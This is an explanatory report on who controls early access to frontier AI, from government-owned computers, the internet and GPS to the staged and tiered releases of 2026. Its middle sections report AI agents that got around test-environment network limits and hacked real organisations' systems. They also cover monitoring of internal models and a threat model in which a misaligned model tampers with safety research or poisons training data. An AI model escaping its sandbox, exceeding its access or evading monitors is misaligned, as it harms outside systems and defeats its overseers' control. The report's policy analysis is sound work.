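# Who Controls Early Access to Powerful AI: Governments, Universities and Businesses as First Users

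## What early access means and how earlier technologies were shared out

Early access to artificial intelligence (AI) means that chosen people or organisations can use a new model before its general release, when any ordinary customer can use it. Who gets early access matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The company that trains a model is its developer. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

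A trained model consists of its weights, usually many billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, train it further and pass it on. Most users never have a copy. They send requests over the internet to machines owned by the developer or a cloud company, which run the model and return the answers. This arrangement lets the developer end a customer's access and add safeguards, meaning filters and training that make the model refuse or redirect dangerous requests. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, the model is called an open-weight model. The developer then gives up most of its control, because it can't adjust access to a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one reason for selling access to its models over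 the internet instead of releasing the weights.

### The usual order of access

A frontier model tends to reach people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first. Their work with it before a release, or without one, is called internal use. Government testers may get access next: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The developer then gives access to partners it chooses, often through a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted outsiders a model, or a less restricted version of it, that others cannot use. Paying customers follow, then everyone else, including people who pay nothing. Occasionally, the developer publishes the model's weights as a last stage.

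The US government has added its own terms under Executive Order 14409. A "covered frontier model" is one that the National Security Agency judges to pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. A "trusted partner" is an organisation chosen to receive a frontier model before general release.

Developers follow these stages by custom more than by rule. They sometimes skip stages, and some models go through the early ones but are never released to the public. Developers also can't set how long a first user's head start lasts, because it ends once others can use an equally capable model, which a rival may release at any time.

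### Four kinds of control

"Control of AI" may mean any of four powers: building a model, using it, deciding who else may use it, and seeing how people use it. Different bodies often hold these powers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had built two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its customers were using them. On June 12 the US government sent Anthropic a letter that barred all non-US nationals from both models, wherever they lived, and Anthropic shut the models off for all customers. The letter was in effect an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government thus decided who could use the models, though it had built neither. It did not own the machines that ran the models and received customers' prompts.

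### Computers, the internet and GPS

In three earlier cases, a single public owner, the US government, held more of these powers. It paid for most of the early development and set the terms on which others got access.

Electronic computers began as an army purchase. In 1943 the US Army wanted artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them, so it backed an untested machine of about 18,000 vacuum tubes (Haddad, *Funding the future*, 2026). Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built the machine and called it ENIAC. It began running in late 1945, after the war had ended. Its first job was an early calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). This history of federal support for computing estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of all funding in the field in the years up to 1960.

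Civilian agencies got computers soon after the military. The National Bureau of Standards, buying for other agencies, ordered the first three Univacs, the earliest commercial machines of their type: one for the Census Bureau and two for the Air Materiel Command. The Census Bureau dedicated its machine in June 1951 and, according to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*, soon used it to tabulate part of the 1950 population census. Universities and research institutes had computers early because government agencies paid for them. The Office of Naval Research supported Whirlwind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and helped pay for John von Neumann's machine in Princeton. Government and industrial laboratories then widely copied the Princeton machine's design.

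Private firms were suppliers before they were important users. IBM built its 701 computer partly because it was assured that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. The government could also find out where the machines were. In 1957, 1959 and 1961, an army laboratory listed every stored-program computer in use in the country, and the National Research Council remarks that it is telling that such a list was even possible.

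Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard whom Haddad interviewed, argues that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. This is plausible as a judgement about money and scale, but harder to accept as a claim about the machine itself, because Manchester University in England took delivery of a Ferranti Mark 1 a few months before the Census Bureau's ceremony (HISTORY.com Editors, 2010, *UNIVAC, the first commercially produced digital computer in the U.S, is dedicated*).

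The internet opened more slowly, and its owner used limits on access as a policy tool. The Defense Department's ARPANET linked four computers in late 1969, according to *Birth of the Commercial Internet* by the National Science Foundation (NSF). ARPANET and most of the networks that followed in the 1970s served closed communities of scholars. In the mid-1980s NSF, which funds university science, started NSFNET to connect researchers to its supercomputer centres. NSF spent $200 million on the programme from 1986 to 1995, according to an Internet Society history by some of the network's builders. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to open it to all qualified users on campus, whatever their subject.

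NSF's *Acceptable Use Policy* barred for-profit activity from the backbone, the long-distance core of the network, with narrow exceptions. But NSF also encouraged the regional networks that fed the backbone to sign up commercial customers. Those customers' traffic could travel locally but not nationally, so companies such as PSI and UUNET built private long-distance lines. The Internet Society calls this result "predictable (and intended)". Commercial networks set up their first direct exchange in 1991.

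NSF then withdrew, later than planned. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes a plan for the regional networks to move to commercial providers by October 31, 1994. All of them missed the deadline, some by three or four months. The backbone service ended on April 30, 1995, about twenty-five years after the first four computers were connected.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest of the three to what AI developers now do, because its owner, the Defense Department, ran one system at two levels of quality. The satellites broadcast a precise signal for authorised military users and a coarser one for everybody else. The department spent more than $10 billion over two decades developing and deploying the system, according to *The Global Positioning System*, a policy study from the research institute RAND (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995).

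The designers of GPS had instructions to consider civil users as early as the founding memo of April 1973, according to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Reagan offered the signal free of charge to the world's civil aviation. That offer is often mistaken for the decision to open GPS to civilians.

From March 25, 1990, the military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability. The satellites sent slightly false clock and orbit data in a coded pattern that authorised receivers could undo. The government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* puts the resulting horizontal error for everyone else at around 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice at midnight on May 1, 2000, six years ahead of the deadline he had set in 1996, and officials expected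 errors of under 20 metres afterwards. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, based the decision on a threat assessment and a new ability to deny the signal in one region at a time.

The *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* adds a less flattering reason. Ground stations at known locations could measure the deliberate error and broadcast corrections, and these services had become so widespread that they were cancelling the military's advantage. Pace and colleagues had already found in 1995 that the degradation made little difference to the accuracy of short- and medium-range missiles, one of the threats that might have justified it. By the end, the restriction mostly affected people who had no workaround.

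### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main difference is who pays for research. When Sputnik launched in 1957, the US government funded nearly two-thirds of American research and development. Industry now funds roughly three-quarters and the government less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). AI has followed the same path. Defence agencies paid for early neural network experiments in the late 1950s, as Haddad notes, but private laboratories now lead the field.

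Now that companies rather than governments pay for development, companies also set the terms of access. The Army, NSF and the Defense Department could set the terms for earlier technologies because they owned them. A government that wants early access to a frontier model today has to buy it, ask for it or use the law to get it, and the developer has usually been using the model for some time already. Officials once studied charging for the civilian GPS signal and concluded that the growth and safety a free signal would bring were worth more than the fees. A company with investors and computing bills can't easily make the same choice. OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for selling access and keeping the weights, and the first was that sales would pay for its research.

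Access is also scarce for a different reason. Few people could use ENIAC because only one was built. A developer can run many copies of a frontier model at once, although serving it widely takes a great deal of computing, so one that limits a finished model to a few dozen organisations has usually chosen to do so. Developers need to justify that choice, and they usually argue that the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, an argument that dates from 2019.

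### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It withheld the full model and released a version about a twelfth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it did so because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the full model.

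Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), the full model with its weights on November 5. The first outsiders to work with the full model were academics at four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's output, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its text.

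Their results influenced the final decision. Readers in Cornell's survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Middlebury's researchers showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any, because there would also have been little misuse if the model was too weak to be useful for it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay probably held back casual users but did little to stop capable laboratories.

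OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and limited who could use it over the internet. On June 11, 2020, it opened a private test to approved applicants, including Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, and it reviewed each customer's product before it could go live. A separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and places for what OpenAI called "a very limited number of researchers". Later that year, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while other users stayed on the internet service. OpenAI ended the waiting list after seventeen months, on November 18, 2021, and said better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It released its image generator, DALL·E 2, in a similar way but faster: 200 artists, researchers and trusted users had access in March 2022, and anyone could sign up by September.

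Restricted release returned on a larger scale on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to offer the model to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave it to a group of companies under the name Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extensive safeguards and reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for approved users. This was similar to how GPS worked before 2000, except that a company rather than a government decided who got the better version.

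The purpose of early access had also changed. Cornell and Middlebury received GPT-2 to study what harm it might do, while the companies in Project Glasswing received a model they could use to find and fix security flaws in their own software before anyone else had a model that could find them.

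## AI companies as the first users of their own models

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the model. The companies in Project Glasswing received it six weeks later, on April 7. Outsiders rarely learn so exactly how long a company uses a model before anyone else does.

Staff at AI companies can start using a model before its training ends, by trying out copies saved during training. When a group of mathematicians published a set of research problems called First Proof, James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, spent a weekend testing a model that was still in training on them. It solved two, and as training went on it solved at least three more, by OpenAI's own estimate.

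Wider use by staff comes next. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review checked whether the model behaved as intended, because Anthropic wanted some assurance that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Testing then revealed the hacking skills that led Anthropic to hold the model back from the public.

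OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra at least 33 days before any outside organisation did. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to on August 1, credited ten new results to "an internal version of Astra". The first outside organisations got the model on September 3, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Part of the delay was deliberate, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

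A developer that delays a release for safety reasons lengthens its own head start, unless it also restricts its staff's access to the model. OpenAI has restricted staff access at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to an unreleased model after failures that its earlier tests had missed, and later restored limited access. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and it monitors everything the models do, including their written reasoning.

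Some models never leave the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz's commentary on the disclosure, *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model may instead be too specialised to sell, or that Anthropic may fear that releasing it would speed up rivals.

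### Fewer limits than customers get

Developers also use versions of their models that customers never see. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of a model without safeguards and uses it to measure dangerous abilities. Hacking tests normally run without the safeguards that block customers from hacking, because testers would learn little about a model's abilities if it refused every request.

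These tests have harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the first three cases only after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and missed the fourth until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

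OpenAI had a larger failure between May and July 2026, when agents in its training runs and hacking tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

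### What the developer gains

AI companies benefit from early access mainly by using their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). OpenAI's researchers have used the company's coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of its later versions.

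Models now write most of the code at the leading developers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. This figure overstates Claude's share of the work, because people still decide much of what to build. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin cites a narrower figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

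It is harder to say how much faster the research goes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. But people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

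Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had made research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its warning line for AI that speeds up its own development. The estimate it gave METR privately was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the line already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

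A speed-up of that size would make internal use more valuable than any other kind of early access. A bank or hospital that gets a model six weeks early gains six weeks of better work. A developer gains that too, but it also gets its next model sooner, and its staff will again be the first to use it. Model 2 may be a small example of this. Mowshowitz notes that it was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, but scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

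### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually broad view of what an unreleased model could do. It posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had produced, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

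In August, Willison had complained that OpenAI published ten successes without saying how many problems it had tried. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this time OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made some headway on about one in eleven. That rate is remarkable for research, where a mathematician may spend years on a single question.

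About 45% of the papers came with proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nobody has to trust OpenAI about the logic in these papers, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem. The other papers need people to check their proofs.

The release also shows how much a developer can do with a model before anyone else has it. OpenAI chose the problems and the release date, and mathematicians saw the results before they could use the model.

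### What the law lets outsiders see

Once a model is on sale, customers, journalists and rivals test it and publish what they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such public findings. The paper compares AI developers with drug companies, which must send the US regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale.

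California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' use of their own models. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from this use and send the state a summary of their assessments every quarter. The law doesn't specify what the summary must include about the models themselves. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that it judges the risk to be low, while saying little about what the model can do or which staff have access to it. Federal legislation could also weaken SB 53. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden significant parts of state law.

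Companies' own rules are even looser. One of Calvin's complaints is that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

The European Union's rules on internal use are less settled. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build other models. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it "remains an open question" whether this exclusion covers heavy internal use.

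Both sides can cite the Act's text. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use, and a model that writes production code every day looks more like a tool in service than an experiment. But the definition refers to use within the EU, and Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The summer's incidents are hard to classify because the developers meant to test in isolation, but the models reached real systems.

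The European Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the AI Act covers companies' internal testing and use of their models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies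 as soon as that month, reportedly over agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Such an investigation could settle whether the Act covers testing that goes wrong but leave open whether it covers a model like Model 2 that staff use at work.

### What an outside reviewer could establish

Developers do let some outsiders examine their internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

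METR's October review is a good test of what an outsider can learn from a developer's documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour the developer did not intend. They used only the company's internal version of the Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

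Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

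The reviewers could thus find gaps in Anthropic's argument and tell that the public version was too flattering, but they couldn't learn from a document how the models behaved. Their agreement with Anthropic's conclusion will also go out of date, because it depends on the models' current abilities, which every new model is meant to extend.

METR got further with its assessment in November, with much more access, but it could publish less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check those conclusions against the redacted evidence.

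Reviewers also cannot draw on a record of public use when they assess an unreleased model such as Model 2. In its May review, METR found Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because the model had been on sale for some time and nobody had reported it automating research in any key field.

### The case for notice and the case for secrecy

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, made an early case for outside oversight in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025). It argued that a model used inside the company that built it can access things no customer can, such as the weights and the systems that train its successors. A misaligned model could tamper with safety research or poison the next model's training data. Insiders could also misuse the model, even to seize power, which raises the question of who is accountable for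 access decisions.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models score on tests of AI research, how much of the company's computing power the models use, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Developers would report benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

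Developers have real reasons to object to disclosure. Figures on computing use could reveal a new training run long before release, and descriptions of how staff use a model could give rivals methods to copy. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Disclosure might also speed up the race if one company sees another shifting its computers to internal research and does the same. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

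These objections are strong against disclosing methods but much weaker against disclosing that a model exists and what it is for. Anthropic disclosed Model 2's existence, main uses and rough strength without revealing its techniques. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose giving the public short summaries and giving regulators and auditors the sensitive details under confidentiality agreements. They concede that this won't help a developer whose real worry is that a regulator would dislike what it saw.

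Anthropic's August report covered models only up to July 15, so readers learned of Model 2 at least a month after staff had it. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment. That would shorten the delay for evaluators, though not necessarily for the public. It would not give evaluators a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

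## How AI companies choose which outsiders get a model early

Most outsiders who use a model early are companies that want it for their own work, and only a few are evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide which of these companies to admit. Anthropic started with a list of chosen organisations and moved to an application process within six months, while OpenAI took applications from the start.

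### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview, including itself. The other eleven were the three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), a bank (JPMorganChase) and a nonprofit (the Linux Foundation). Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic's staff had first used it six weeks before the announcement, so the company's head start over those partners was less than six weeks.

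Partners could use the model only for defensive security work, meaning finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, the freely shared code that much other software relies on. This could include penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find ways an intruder could get in. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

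Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but most organisations had to wait for an invitation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the company's account teams would contact the customers on an initial "allow-list". Anthropic's general terms also exclude firms controlled from countries where it doesn't sell its models, including China and Russia. Under a rule Anthropic announced in September 2025, this covers any firm more than half owned by companies based in such a country, wherever the firm operates.

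On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

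In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave a criterion for choosing partners, which was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few places, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update. But it favours large organisations and their suppliers, and would exclude a small town's water company however badly it needed help.

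Outsiders couldn't check how Anthropic applied the test, because the company didn't publish a full list of members or the method behind its estimates. It said new members had to meet its security requirements but didn't say what they were. The 100-million figure applied only to "most" partners, so some got in on other grounds. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem with choosing alone, since in April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run large security projects of this kind.

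Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported in June in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Lobbying presumably worked best for firms that already knew someone at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can say how much it influenced who got access. Unauthorised users also reached the model on launch day.

### The idea of structured access

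The reasoning behind these programmes predates the models. In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should give people restricted access to a powerful model instead of publishing it or withholding it entirely. The developer keeps the weights, limits what users can do, and stops them from modifying the model to get around the limits. OpenAI's internet service for GPT-3 already worked roughly like this.

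Shevlane's proposal was mostly about how people use a model, while *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concentrated on who gets it. They proposed "differential access", which would give people who defend computer systems better tools than attackers get. A developer could promote a fairly harmless tool to defenders, manage access to a riskier one, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except selected defenders. Project Glasswing began close to the last option, and Anthropic's current programme is closer to managed access.

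### Fable and Mythos

Until June, an organisation either had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview or did not. Anthropic then split its next model into Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted users. It could do this because much of the protection is in classifiers, which are AI systems separate from the model that check for dangerous requests.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with those for cybersecurity.

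According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model, Opus 4.8. But the classifiers that trigger the switch affected some users much more than others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 could get most answers from the older model. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it later loosened the ones for biology.

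The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. In most of Anthropic's applications, Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 was already on sale at the start of June, so an ordinary user whose cybersecurity question is flagged in December gets an answer from a model at least six months old.

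### Applying for Mythos

Customers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two schemes, one for security work and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The security scheme, which Anthropic relaunched on October 6, has three tiers. All three include Mythos, but with different safeguards, so you can no longer tell from the model's name what a customer can do with it.

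The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. It has more safeguards than the higher tiers and is open to individuals with a paid subscription, including independent researchers and people who look for software flaws in return for rewards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks them for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days. Only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, but by this autumn individual subscribers could apply for its successor.

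Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. It allows up to 75 users. Applicants need evidence of their work. An established testing firm needs only a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. These requirements screen out impostors but also make it hard for a new company to qualify.

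Specialized Access, for up to 25 users per organisation, covers attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and that the tier below blocks work they need to do, so running a power grid isn't enough to qualify.

Anthropic now judges applicants by the work they do, instead of choosing the organisations whose software matters most. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without fresh approval for current models, so an organisation that Anthropic chose in April under unpublished rules has an advantage over a similar one that applies today.

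Applicants can at least find out why they might be refused, because in October Anthropic listed five factors it considers: the kind of work, whether Anthropic can verify the organisation, the legal environment the organisation operates in, who ultimately benefits from the work, and the tier. The legal environment matters because a government might force a company to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It treats all of these as reasons to hesitate, not fixed rules, which leaves it a great deal of discretion.

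### OpenAI's programmes

In February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider initiative that combines its models with tools for finding and fixing flaws, and Trusted Access for Cyber became the rules for admission. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called this approach "more open" than Anthropic's, "but still carefully gated".

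Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outside filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI has trained specially for security work. Daybreak Red exists because removing the filters does not change what a model has learned to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% without. The specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

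These figures measure willingness to help more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the general model in another OpenAI test, which rewarded finding serious flaws and reporting them well, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. But willingness matters to defenders, many of whom had met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

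OpenAI has been more selective with its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. It released the model on November 5 to a chosen group of Daybreak Red customers and said the others would get it later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "critical", one level above its predecessor's. In OpenAI's tests, it turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

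OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models, for biology. It launched the first model on April 16 for approved businesses in the United States, and early customers included Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an applicant must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11.

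GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading papers and planning experiments, while Research has the stronger models and covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Organisations that need only OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can apply to a third scheme. Its terms, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to name someone who watches for insider threats.

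### The rules compared

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations for the lowest tier; only organisations for the other two | Individuals and organisations that do authorised security work | Organisations with a business contract; laboratories at US universities through a separate plan |
| What the company checks | Identity, type of work and account security; professional record for the higher tiers | Identity, intended use, risk and the applicant's ability to improve security for others | Purpose of the research, controls against misuse, and security |
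| What the company logs | Prompts and answers, for 30 days by default on Mythos; some organisations have exemptions | OpenAI monitors use; approval brings no automatic exemption from data retention | OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research; approval brings no automatic exemption from data retention |
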